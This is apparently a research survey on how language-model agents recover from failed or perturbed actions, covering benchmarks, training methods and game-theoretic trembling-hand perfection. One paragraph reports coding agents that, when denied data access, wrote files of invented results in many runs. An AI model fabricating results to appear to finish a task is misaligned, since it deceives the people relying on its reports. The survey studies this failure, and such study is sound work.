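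A follow-up with 13 open models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, compared keeping the failed call with deleting it, using the same notice and guidance in both cases. Keeping the call raised the share of right actions by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models and 5.3 points in the larger ones. Nearly all of this gain came from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and without them the difference was slightly negative in both groups. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after unrecoverable errors 95% of the time with the ordinary tool message, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and a new message added. A change meant to improve recovery can therefore remove a good response that the model already had.

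Woo and colleagues also tested 30 moments in real coding sessions, using one model from each group. Keeping the call and adding the new message raised the rate of right actions by 34.4 percentage points over the ordinary tool message for both models. It beat deleting the call by 4.5 points for one model, which could easily be chance, and by 12.2 points for the other. These figures come from only six sessions, so they may not generalize far.

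Finally, they built software that detects failures from the text of tool results and adds the new message automatically. They tried it on two benchmarks:

- On ToolMaze, which tests recovery from tool failures, it raised the success rate on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.
- On Loud/Quiet, a set of 24 longer tasks, it made no measurable difference. The changes were −1.1 and +0.5 points.

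Woo and colleagues suggest that Loud/Quiet showed no gain because it scores the final state of a whole task, while the message affects only one decision. Their software also gives no guidance when a tool is missing, one of the faults in that benchmark. Detection was also weak on ToolMaze, where the software gave the right guidance for 29.8% of visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. A comparison program that knew the exact kind of fault scored another 16.8 and 18.5 points higher, even though it put its guidance in the less effective place. Knowing why a call failed may therefore matter more than where the guidance appears.

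A failed call can also lead an agent to invent results, which is worse than giving up. In one test, a data service denied a coding agent access to data it needed. Without the added message, the agent wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The size of the change is encouraging, though each model had only six tasks.

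Small language models can repeat calls that are bound to fail. Woo and colleagues cite *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), which tested models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. By their account, leaving a record of the failed call in the context raised the probability of repeating it from 0.06 to 0.54. A description of the failure written by the surrounding software removed 76% of this increase, which would bring the probability down to about 0.18. However, models repeated the call most often when they retried from a clean context with no trace of the failure, so the 0.06 must come from some other comparison. The high repeat rate makes sense if a model given the same input tends to make the same choice. Deleting a failed call from the context removes a bad example, but it also removes the only evidence that the call doesn't work.

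The controlled scenarios used read-only tools, and none of these tests measured the harm from repeating a call that had taken effect despite timing out. Woo and colleagues say that advice to retry should apply only to calls that are safe to repeat. For other calls, they say the software should first check whether the original call took effect.

### Benchmarks that corrupt the input instead

Many robustness tests for agents change what the agent reads but not its actions. For example, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters one of four inputs: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work or the description of a tool. It removes needed information, adds irrelevant information or introduces an error. Across ten models, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on a benchmark of professional work and from 25.0 to 18.4 on a benchmark of software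 tasks.

These losses are large, but they measure robustness to bad information. They don't show how well an agent would cope if, for example, the software approved a refund the agent had meant to refuse.

Changes to tool descriptions are a borderline case. Xu and colleagues sometimes change a tool's name in the description but not in the program behind it. The agent then makes a call that fails, and it faces the same problem as after any other failed call. If the description gives the right name but misstates what the tool does, the call runs without an error. Rewriting descriptions lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool, probably because nothing alerts the agent to its misunderstanding.

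Benchmarks of tool failures often mix perturbations of actions with perturbations of observations. ToolMaze and Loud/Quiet both include visible errors, such as a timeout that blocks a call, and silent faults, in which a call appears to work but returns a wrong result. A wrong result corrupts an observation, so a single score that combines the two can't show how well an agent handles actions that weren't executed.

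### Expected Recovery Regret

A success rate after failures doesn't reveal how much better an agent could have done, since some failures leave no good option. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a measure that allows for this. Their Expected Recovery Regret is the extra loss of a policy π compared with the best possible recovery policy π\* under the same random faults:

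ERR(π) = E[L(π) − L(π\*)].

L is the sum of the losses from all steps, with later steps discounted by γ = 0.9. Each step's loss is a penalty for the tokens it used, plus 1 if the step ends in an unresolved tool failure. In principle, this separates avoidable losses from unavoidable ones, as in the two-route example.

Nobody knows π\* in a realistic environment, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu propose to predict the regret from an "efficiency score":

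ES = R/(1 + 0.5C), with predicted regret (1 − ES)/(1 − γ) = 10(1 − ES).

Here R is the share of runs that succeed, and C is their token cost on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs at a cost of 0.4 has an efficiency score of 0.67 and a predicted regret of 3.3. The paper reports that predictions came within 5% of the observed regret in tests of recovery methods on four tool-use benchmarks. An agent with no recovery method had a predicted regret of 6.88 and an observed regret of 7.17. For the best method, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87.

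That last figure conflicts with how Vuddanti and Chittiprolu define observed regret. Since π\* is unknown, they substitute the best of the tested policies. Compared with itself, that policy should have zero regret, yet the best one in their main results has a regret of 1.87. The formula also gives zero only to an agent that always succeeds at no cost, so it can't correctly predict regret relative to a reference policy that sometimes fails. They acknowledge that the shared reference might explain part of the close fit, and that they haven't yet repeated the test with a stronger or weaker one. Until someone resolves these problems, the "law" in their title is better treated as a hypothesis.

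The measure also leaves out lasting damage to the environment, which an agent can cause by acting but not by writing text alone. Its loss counts only failed calls and tokens, so an agent that restores a user's files and one that leaves them overwritten can have the same regret. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say that their formula doesn't hold over long periods if recovery permanently changes the environment or the agent's memory. The definition of regret could include a loss for lasting damage, but someone would have to decide how to weigh a lost file against wasted tokens.

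## Can language-model agents be trained to withstand such perturbations?

Developers often train language-model agents on examples in which little goes wrong, so the agents get almost no practice with faults. Some recent training methods provide this practice by adding noise to the agent's network, putting mistakes and corrections in its transcripts, or making its tools unreliable.

### Noise in the network

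In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on WebShop, the simulated shop. When they removed the 20% of channels in its feed-forward layers that scored as least important, the share of tasks it completed fell from 57.0% to 2.3%. (A channel is one of the intermediate numbers that such a layer computes for each token, and developers remove channels to reduce the computation a model needs.) On ALFWorld, the simulated household, success fell from 87.6% to 41.7%.

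Pruning perturbs the policy, so the environment still executes whatever action the agent chooses. In one test, rounding an agent's weights to 6 bits caused it to keep clicking the size until it ran out of steps, even though it had already selected the right product, color and size.

The proposed remedy is Stable Perturbation-Robust Policy Optimization (SPrPO), which trains the agent with noise in its network. Let ξ be a random perturbation of limited size, J(ξ) the return of the perturbed policy, and J̄ the average of J(ξ) over all such perturbations. Wang and colleagues call a policy robust, for a tolerance τ and a probability q, if

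Pr[J(ξ) ≥ J̄ − τ] ≥ 1 − q.

In words, the return may fall more than τ below the average perturbed return only with probability q or less.

This definition compares a perturbed policy with the average perturbed policy, not with the unperturbed one. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time without perturbation and exactly 5% of the time under every perturbation satisfies it for any τ and q, and so does an agent that always fails. By contrast, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time under four fifths of the perturbations and 60% under the rest averages 84%, so it fails the definition at τ = 0.05 and q = 0.1, although it does far better than the other two under every perturbation. Because the definition measures consistency, a useful test must also report unperturbed performance and the average perturbed return. The experiments report success rates both with and without perturbations.

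### Why the guarantee depends on variance

A training update can raise the average perturbed return and still make the policy worse under many individual perturbations. Let m be a lower bound on the average improvement and v an upper bound on its variance across perturbations. Wang and colleagues prove that an update does no harm under at least a share 1 − q of perturbations if

m ≥ √(v(1 − q)/q).

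For q = 0.1, the average improvement must be at least three times the standard deviation. With Gaussian noise, the relevant variance is at most Σσᵢ²Sᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the noise on channel i and Sᵢ measures how sharply the estimated improvement changes with that noise. Putting less noise on sensitive channels therefore makes the condition easier to meet.

A second theorem shows that repeated updates of this kind lead to a policy that meets the definition of robustness. But any starting policy that satisfies the theorem's assumption already meets that definition. Apart from a small share of perturbations, the standard deviation of its return must be below τ√q/4, which implies robustness by the inequality used in the proof. The theorem therefore shows that training can preserve this kind of consistency without lowering the average perturbed return, but not that training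 can make a fragile policy robust.

The practical algorithm only approximates the conditions in the theory:

1. Draw a random ξ for each feed-forward channel and multiply the channel's value by 1 + ξ.
2. Run the noisy agent on a batch of tasks, and update its weights by reinforcement learning with the same noise in place.
3. Replay the batch once to measure the gradient of the training objective with respect to each channel's noise.
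4. Set the next noise level for each channel to ρm̂/|g|, where g is that channel's gradient, m̂ is a rough estimate of the expected improvement and ρ sets the overall scale. A channel with four times the gradient gets a quarter of the noise.

The replay is the main reason that each training step took about 67% longer on ALFWorld and 78% longer on WebShop.

### Results by type of perturbation

All the experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, without written reasoning. The table shows average success rates over three random seeds. "Ordinary" means the same reinforcement learning without noise.

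| Perturbation of the network | WebShop, ordinary | WebShop, SPrPO | ALFWorld, ordinary | ALFWorld, SPrPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 60.0% | 87.6% | 91.9% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 45.9% | 53.1% | 84.8% | 89.8% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 18.7% | 30.1% | 65.0% | 75.9% |
| Random removal of 1% of channels | 44.3% | 54.9% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Random removal of 5% of channels | 12.2% | 20.9% | 54.6% | 64.6% |
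| Pruning of 10% of channels | 30.1% | 43.9% | 72.4% | 83.2% |
| Pruning of 20% of channels | 2.3% | 12.4% | 41.7% | 47.1% |
| Pruning of 30% of individual weights | 51.5% | 59.5% | 87.4% | 91.0% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 45.2% | 55.7% | 87.0% | 91.2% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.6% | 8.2% | 47.8% | 48.1% |

SPrPO helped agents withstand several perturbations they hadn't encountered in training, though it made little difference under 4-bit quantization. Even with this training, pruning 20% of the channels left the WebShop agent almost useless.

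Two other ways of adding noise worked less well. Equal noise on every channel lowered unperturbed success on WebShop to 50.6%, and noise chosen to do the most harm lowered it to 52.3%. Training with the second kind collapsed until Wang and colleagues reduced the noise scale from 0.1 to 0.005, but it gave the best result on ALFWorld at 4 bits, 59.6%.

The share of its success that an agent retains under perturbation can mislead, as an experiment that removed one part of SPrPO shows. When the noise no longer depended on each channel's sensitivity, the WebShop agent retained 99% of its unperturbed success at 6 bits, compared with 93% for the full method. It also retained a larger share under the other four perturbations tested. But its unperturbed success was only 48.8%, and the full method completed more tasks in every condition. Protecting the sensitive channels therefore seems to help mainly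 by preserving unperturbed performance.

The benefit also depends on tuning. With half as much training noise, success at 6 bits was 39.5%, lower than with no training noise, although results varied a lot between seeds. None of the tests replaced the action that the environment executed, so they don't show how an SPrPO agent would respond if software ran a different call from the one the agent wrote.

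### Practicing recovery from failed tools

An agent can also learn from transcripts in which something goes wrong and the right response follows. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the loss, including those of any wrong action. Developers can "mask" the wrong action, which keeps it in the context but removes it from the loss, so the model learns to respond to the error without learning to make it. DART similarly trains robots by adding noise to an expert's commands but recording the intended ones.

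*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu et al., 2025) built more than 50,000 training examples from records of tool use by inserting failures, such as timeouts and malformed results, and having GPT-5 write the recoveries. The training loss covers the successful transcripts and counts the tokens after a "Recovery:" tag twice. When a tool fails at run time, PALADIN also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and carries out the recovery listed for it.

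The table shows the share of failures from which each agent recovered, separating the effects of training and lookup. In CRITIC, a comparison method, a second model checks each call and the agent chooses from a list of prepared recoveries.

| Model | No special training | PALADIN without lookup | Full PALADIN | CRITIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% | 76.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 81.7% |
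| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% | 63.4% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% | 89.9% |

Without lookup, PALADIN still beats the untrained models by 27 to 38 percentage points, but it falls below CRITIC on all four models, so its lead over CRITIC depends on the lookup. GPT-5 simulated the tools and graded the results, which may favor agents trained on recoveries that GPT-5 wrote. The paper claims that the skill extends to unfamiliar failures, but all except one of the scores it quotes for them match those in its main test, so they add little evidence.

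PALADIN trains the agent mainly on failures caused by tools. The agent learns to retry, correct a call, switch tools or stop, but gets little practice at undoing a successful call that should not have run.

### Practicing recovery from the agent's own mistakes

Errors that researchers insert can be much easier to notice than an agent's own. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year, caused 57.3% of the failures. In two earlier training sets, by contrast, most errors were faulty execution, such as invalid clicks. Of the errors that *CUA-Recovery* annotated, 78.1% became visible only three or more steps later, with a median of 17 steps.

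One study built training examples from real failures. It rebuilt the computer's state at some point after the mistake, let a model continue with hints about what had gone wrong, and kept the continuation only if a program confirmed that it completed the task. It then removed the hints and trained on the continuations. After training on 8,577 of these examples, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B noticed 35.2% of the errors in held-out tests, up from 19.9%. It also improved on MyPCBench, where tasks start without an error. The share of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%.

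In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for agents that type commands into a terminal. They saved the state of the machine after Qwen3.5-9B failed a task, then had a stronger model repair it. They computed the training loss only on the stronger model's tokens. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the agent made 16 attempts to recover from one of its own recent failures and received a reward for success. As in DAgger, the training states changed as the agent improved, so it didn't keep practicing on mistakes it no longer made.

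ReTerm raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, from 20.2% to 34.8%. TMax-9B, a model of the same size trained on terminal tasks without this recovery method, scored 27.2%. Training on terminal tasks alone might therefore explain about half the gain, though the two scores may come from different test setups. Xie and colleagues also report that the ReTerm model recovered more often than a model trained by standard reinforcement learning in all five categories of error they examined. However, ReTerm's exercises prompt the agent to recover, so they give it less practice at noticing errors on its own than Hu and colleagues' exercises do.

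### Does the training also teach the error?

If the training loss includes a wrong action, the model learns to produce it. Suppose one in ten training examples contains the same wrong action at the same point. A model that fits the training data perfectly will take that action there one time in ten, even if every example containing the error goes on to correct it.

The most direct test comes from *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trains agents to fix software. It keeps the whole transcript in the context but excludes from the loss any response that triggered an error message, unless the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. This raised performance by more than 2 points, which supports the concern that training on errors teaches agents to repeat them. However, the test measured overall performance, not how often the agent repeated the excluded errors. The agent was also still trained on wrong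 actions that produced no error message.

Other methods identify the mistakes differently. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), a stronger model marks the agent's wrong steps as the agent works. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) addresses one fault in customer-support agents, which repeated a call after an empty result in about 5% to 7% of cases. The training examples contain two extra copies of the call, followed by the message the real software gives when it blocks a repeat. Because the copies are masked, the agent learns only how to respond to the message, by ending the conversation or continuing with the task.

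Masking wrong actions from the loss isn't always appropriate, because an early guess can be useful even if it is wrong. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (*Speculative Interaction Agents*, 2026) trained voice assistants to start calling tools before the user finishes speaking. In 10% of the training examples, the assistant makes a wrong call and later changes or removes it. They describe masking only the last token before an interruption, so the loss apparently includes the wrong calls. The software limits the harm by holding back any call that would change data until the request is complete.

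On recordings of natural speech, these assistants sometimes repeated actions. The version based on Qwen2.5-3B completed 13.6% of requests, compared with 22.0% for one with ordinary fine-tuning. Training on wrong calls may have contributed to these problems, but the assistants also had to act on incomplete requests, and Hooper and colleagues didn't test a version trained without the wrong calls.

### Reinforcement learning with unreliable tools

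In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning with two kinds of noise. Simulated users gave vague, inconsistent or redundant requests, and tools returned errors, incomplete results, misleading information or unnecessary detail. At least half of the attempts at each task remained free of noise, and the training program scored noisy attempts only against other noisy ones. It increased the noise whenever the agent's success rate with noise came within 5 percentage points of its success rate without noise.

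They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on six types of customer-service and booking tasks with noise. These are the success rates, averaged over the six types:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Training with noise improved results for both models and on every type of task, but ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for more than half of the total gain. Chen, Cai and colleagues report that training with noise also improved performance on tests without noise.

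Too much noise can hinder learning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) made tool calls fail at random during training. The trained agents performed about as well as usual when the failure rate was low, but clearly worse when it was 10%. The paper attributes this to the agent completing too few tasks to learn what success requires. If a task needs ten calls, for example, the chance that none fails is 90% at a failure rate of 1%, but only 35% at 10%. This is a reason to introduce noise gradually, as Chen, Cai and colleagues did.

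### From bad tool results to wrong actions

Nobody appears to have tested whether an agent trained on bad tool results also becomes better at handling its own wrong actions. Chen, Cai and colleagues add noise to what the agent reads after a tool call, not to its choice of call.

The closest evidence concerns a different kind of transfer, from altered inputs to failures that occur while a tool is running. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on altered tool descriptions and other inputs. The training included no runtime failures, but it closed about 27% of the gap between the model's performance with and without them. The paper suggests that the model had learned to keep retrying.

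The habit of retrying failed calls might not help with a wrong action. A failed call often returns an error message and may leave the environment unchanged, so another attempt can be enough. If an agent cancels the wrong order, the tool returns a success message, and repeating the call doesn't restore the order.

A direct test would train some agents with tool noise and others without it, then compare them while software replaces some of their calls with other valid ones. It would need to measure task success and check, using a method like ReTRACE, whether the agents repaired the damage caused by the replacements.

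## What is the strategy space of a learned policy, and what counts as a small deviation in it?

A researcher who tests an agent by replacing some of its actions has to decide which substitutes are possible and how likely each one is. Game theorists have had a precise way to describe small mistakes since 1975, but it requires a list of everything a player could do. Such a list exists for a simple card game, but nobody can write one for a policy stored in a neural network, so it is unclear which other policies count as close to it.

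### A strategy is a complete plan

In game theory, a strategy is a plan for every decision the player might face, including decisions that the plan itself makes impossible to reach. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, define a pure strategy as one action for every information set, which is a group of positions that the player can't tell apart. A player with three information sets and two actions at each has 2³ = 8 pure strategies. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and the player draws one before the game starts. A behavior strategy assigns a probability to each action at each information set, and the player draws an action at every decision. In these terms, reinforcement learning policies are behavior strategies.

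A language model with a maximum context length also has finitely many pure strategies, but far too many to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible contexts of exactly ten tokens. A pure strategy picks one of 100,000 next tokens for each context, which gives 100,000 to the power of 10⁵⁰ strategies for those contexts alone. A particular network can produce only some of these, because the same weights determine its choices in every context. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that reinforcement learning researchers take the strategy space to be whatever the architecture can represent. That set is well defined, but in practice we can specify a strategy in it only by giving the network's weights.

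### Trembling-hand perfection

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Some Nash equilibria depend on the assumption that neither player ever plays an action by mistake. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which both players receive a payoff of 0 if the first plays a and the second plays d, and 1 otherwise.

| | Second player: c | Second player: d |
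|---|---|---|
| First player: a | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The pairs (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) are all Nash equilibria. If the second player intends c but plays d with probability 0.01, the first player earns 0.99 on average from a and 1 from b, so a is no longer a best response and (a, c) is not robust to the slip. Similarly, (b, d) is not robust because if the first player intends b but plays a with probability 0.01, the second player earns 0.99 on average from d and 1 from c. Only (b, c) is robust to slips by either player, because b and c each guarantee a payoff of 1 to the player who chooses them.

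Reinhard Selten's definition of 1975 extends this check to any finite game:

1. Give every action at every decision a small positive minimum probability, so that no player can avoid mistakes entirely.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this perturbed game.
3. Shrink all the minimums towards zero and follow the equilibrium as they shrink.

A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one way of shrinking the minimums.

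Because the mistakes become vanishingly rare, the definition mostly settles ties between actions that are equally good when nobody slips. It doesn't help an agent with a known error rate decide how much to give up for safety. In the two-route example, an agent that slips 1% of the time should take the safe route, but the agent eventually takes the short route as its slips become rarer.

Some researchers therefore keep the error rate fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2020) studies games with so many players that each one responds only to the overall distribution of the others. Its equilibrium strategy must be the best of those that give every action at least a fixed minimum probability. The choice of rate can matter a lot. In *Decoding trust* (2023), two Q-learning players kept making occasional random moves after their strategies had settled.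 Trust between them fell steadily as these moves became more frequent.

### Slips at one decision and slips in a whole plan

Selten's definition lets players slip separately at each decision. One could instead let a mistake replace a player's whole plan with another, but this gives weaker protection against bad instructions for decisions that the plan normally never reaches. Suppose a player can stop, which pays 2, or continue to a second decision, where a good action pays 1 and a bad one pays 0. Consider the plan "stop, but choose the bad action if the second decision arises". If mistakes replace whole plans, the bad instruction does no harm, because a player following this plan always stops. If mistakes occur at each decision, the player may continue by accident and then follow the bad instruction, so this plan does worse than one that stops but has the good action as its second instruction.

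Marchesi and Gatti note that trembles over whole plans don't generally prevent poor play in parts of the game that the equilibrium never reaches. An agent that should recover from its own slips therefore needs the version of the equilibrium with trembles at each decision.

Slips at single decisions can also favor the action that looks less cautious. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes two warehouse robots. The first fulfills orders and can move slowly, or move quickly and risk breaking something. The second sees which the first does and decides whether to patrol, which lets it repair damage but may block the first robot. Suppose the second robot plans to patrol only if the first moves quickly. The first robot then expects a payoff of 2 at either speed. If the second robot does the opposite of its plan 1% of the time, the first robot's expected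 payoff is 2.02 for moving quickly and 1.99 for moving slowly. Moving quickly becomes its only optimal choice, because it benefits when the second robot mistakenly skips a patrol and is hindered when the second robot mistakenly patrols.

We must also choose whose mistakes to consider. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, explain that players in Selten's extensive-form perfect equilibrium allow for future mistakes by everyone, including themselves, whereas players in a quasi-perfect equilibrium allow only for their opponents' future mistakes. An agent whose own commands may go wrong therefore needs an extensive-form perfect equilibrium.

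### Does random exploration lead to this equilibrium?

Garrido-Merchán claims that a learner that explores at random "implicitly targets" trembling-hand perfection. In the game above, this is true as long as exploration continues. Suppose each learner picks one of its two actions at random 2% of the time. When the second learner prefers c, it still plays d 1% of the time, so the first learner's average reward is 0.99 from a and 1 from b. Given enough experience, the first learner will prefer b.

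The learner could need many tries to detect the gap, though. If each reward had added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, it would need about 80,000 tries of each action before the gap of 0.01 was twice its standard error. The gap also shrinks as exploration declines, so a learner that stops exploring early may stay with action a.

In larger games, the claim has less support. Garrido-Merchán's own survey covers proofs about a broad class of learning rules, in which players adjust their strategies without using the other players' payoffs. No rule in this class reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. Since every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, no rule in the class reaches a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium in every game either. The survey also covers results in which noisy independent learners settle on the equilibrium that is safer when the other player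 is unpredictable, even if another equilibrium gives both of them a higher payoff. Both equilibria can be trembling-hand perfect, so Selten's definition doesn't explain that choice.

The learning algorithm also determines which mistakes the learned policy takes into account. Q-learning can account for a partner's random moves but not for its own later ones, much as in a quasi-perfect equilibrium. SARSA accounts for both, so it is closer to Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

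Random exploration pushes learners away from choices like a, but it does not guarantee in general that they reach a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. Researchers who want an algorithm that finds these equilibria reliably add more than exploration. *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) combines minimum probabilities for every action with a regularization term, which ensures that the perturbed problem has only one equilibrium.

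### Tokens, tool calls or whole tasks

Selten's definition requires a list of decisions and the actions available at each. Whether an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect can depend on that list. The pair (a, c) fails only because the second player might play d by mistake. If c were that player's only action, a and b would always give the first player the same payoff, and (a, c) would be trembling-hand perfect.

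For a language-model agent, it isn't clear what one item on the list should be, because a decision could be the choice of a token, a tool call or an approach to a whole task. The table shows what a 1% error rate means for each unit, assuming a tool call has 50 tokens, a task has 20 calls and errors are independent.

| Unit with a 1% error rate | Calls containing an error | 20-call tasks free of error |
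|---|---|---|
| Token | 39% | 0.004% |
| Tool call | 1% | 82% |
| Whole task | 0.05%, if a failed task has one bad call | 99% |

A 1% error rate is therefore very severe per token but fairly mild per call. Spoiling only 1% of calls would require an error rate of about 0.02% per token, or one token in 5,000.

These figures count every wrong token as an error in the call, which is too strict for some tokens and too lenient for others. A changed word in a polite email may do no harm, while a changed digit in an account number may send money to a stranger. One wrong token can also redirect everything after it. If a perturbation changes "archive" to "delete" at the beginning of a call, the model may complete a valid call to delete the same file, so an error in one token has the same effect as replacing the whole call. Other wrong calls would require many separate token errors, so small trembles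 over tokens would almost never produce them, although trembles over calls could.

The same question is simpler for robots, since an engineer can perturb each motor command, each chunk of commands or each target position.

### Which wrong action should replace the right one?

*Using Simulated Annealing to Calculate the Trembles of Trembling Hand Perfection* describes a tremble with two quantities, the chance of an error and the probability of each strategy when one occurs. The second is needed because the error rate alone doesn't determine what happens when an error occurs. The probabilistic model of perturbed actions has the same two parts, with α as the chance of an error and the adversary's policy as the distribution over actions when one occurs.

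Selten's definition leaves the second part open, since an equilibrium only has to survive *some* pattern of vanishing mistakes. Suppose the second player in the earlier game could also slip to a third action, e, against which a yields 1 and b yields 0. Suppose also that c is clearly the second player's best action. The first player should then choose b if slips to d are more common than slips to e, and a if they are less common. Both (a, c) and (b, c) are therefore trembling-hand perfect, and the definition doesn't identify the safer one.

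The simplest distribution gives every wrong action the same probability, but when actions are text, this almost always produces nonsense. Suppose a command has five tokens and a billion five-token sequences are valid commands. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible sequences, so a random one is valid with probability 10⁻¹⁶. Replacing only one token still rarely produces a valid command. If 20 of the 100,000 tokens would turn the intended command into a different valid one, only one random replacement in 5,000 does so. The rest mostly produce commands that the software rejects. Such a test measures how an agent handles failed commands, and reveals little about how it would handle a valid command it didn't intend.

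At the other extreme, a researcher can ask a model to disrupt the task, as ReTRACE does. This reliably produces valid actions with serious effects, but deliberate disruption is not a small deviation. An agent that recovers from it only 10% of the time might still recover from most of its ordinary mistakes.

Proper equilibrium, a refinement of Nash equilibrium that Roger Myerson defined in 1978, requires the probability of a mistake to be at most a small fraction of the probability of any mistake that loses less payoff. Garrido-Merchán points out that uniform exploration lacks this property but Boltzmann exploration has it, since it makes an action exponentially less likely as its estimated value falls.

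A language model computes token probabilities with the same kind of exponential formula, but pretraining makes its scores reflect which text is likely to come next, which need not match the value of an action. When the intended action is "reply", an agent may therefore be more likely to write "reply all" by mistake than a misspelled command, although "reply all" could expose a private message and the misspelling would only produce an error. Reinforcement learning may make the scores reflect the value of actions more closely, but it isn't guaranteed to make the worst mistakes the rarest.

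### One change in the weights alters many choices

Independent slips also don't describe a fault in the network correctly. Suppose a controller makes 100 decisions per episode, of which 1% are wrong on average. If the errors are independent slips, 63% of episodes contain at least one error, and fewer than one in 100 million contain more than ten. If the errors instead come from faulty weights in one of every hundred copies of the controller, and a faulty copy gets every decision wrong, then 1% of episodes consist entirely of errors and the rest contain none.

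Independent slips and the faulty weights have the same average error rate but different failure rates. If one error ruins the task, independent slips cause failure in 63% of episodes and the faulty weights in 1%. If the task tolerates ten errors, independent slips almost never cause failure, but the faulty weights still cause it in 1% of episodes.

A random change to the weights is like a draw from a mixed strategy, because one draw settles the agent's choices in every state. Hammond and colleagues show that if a player remembers all its past moves and information, then for any mixed strategy there is a behavior strategy that produces the same outcomes. In the example of the faulty controller, this behavior strategy would err with probability 0.01 at the first decision. It would then err every time if the first action was an error, and never if it was right. These later probabilities of 0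 and 1 are very different from small independent trembles. A controller without memory couldn't follow such a strategy, because it couldn't use its first action to determine the rest.

Hammond and colleagues also distinguish between changing one decision and changing the rule that produces it. An outside force that changes only one decision leaves the players' rules as they were, but if it changes the rule before the players choose their strategies, other players may respond by changing their own rules. For example, a delivery robot that slips once might surprise its partner once, but the partner can plan a different route if it knows that new weights make the robot turn left at every junction.

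### Choices in states that training never reached

A complete plan specifies an action for every possible state, but a policy is trained only on the states it visits. In other states, the network still produces an action, which depends on how it generalizes from the states it was trained on. That action may be sensible if the new state resembles familiar ones, but training has not rewarded the policy for choosing well there.

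Nash equilibria have a similar weakness. Kroer and colleagues point out that a Nash strategy in a two-player zero-sum game may play badly in positions that the equilibrium never reaches. If an opponent makes a serious mistake, the strategy can lose everything it gained from the mistake and still guarantee the value of the game. Selten's minimum probabilities fix this by ensuring that every position sometimes occurs, so a poor choice there lowers the strategy's expected payoff. When Kroer and colleagues built a small minimum probability into a fast algorithm for solving games, play improved greatly in rarely reached positions, and the algorithm converged about as quickly as before.

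Their algorithm works through an explicit game tree. They note that linear programming, another approach, is impractical beyond roughly 10⁸ positions. Methods like theirs can handle larger games, but each step usually takes time proportional to the size of the game. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already has 10¹⁰ possible two-token contexts, so no such method can visit them all.

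A policy's reward can depend heavily on how it acts in situations outside its training. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a simulated grid, then repeated the training, changing only the random seed. When they paired agents from different runs, the average reward fell by 34.2% on the smallest map, and by 62.5% and 71.7% on two larger ones. In two other games, where the agents had little need to coordinate, it fell by only 0.3% and 2.2%.

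In laser tag, swapping one policy for another that differed only in its random seed was a large deviation. Part of the resulting loss in performance probably arose because a new partner leads an agent into states it has rarely seen. The original partners may also have developed habits that suited only each other, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

### Working definitions and what they leave out

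One practical response is to define a fixed interface in which each action is a valid tool call or a choice from a numbered menu. The probabilistic model then applies directly.

However, the results then depend on the interface as well as the policy. Suppose an agent has 20 tools, one of which erases a folder, and 1% of its calls go to a different tool at random. Each time it intends to use one of the other 19 tools, it has about a 0.05% chance of erasing the folder by mistake. If it had to delete the folder's 30 files with separate calls, errors at the same rate would almost never erase them all, even though the agent's judgment was no better. Many tools also accept free text, such as the body of an email, and listing the alternatives to these arguments is again a problem.

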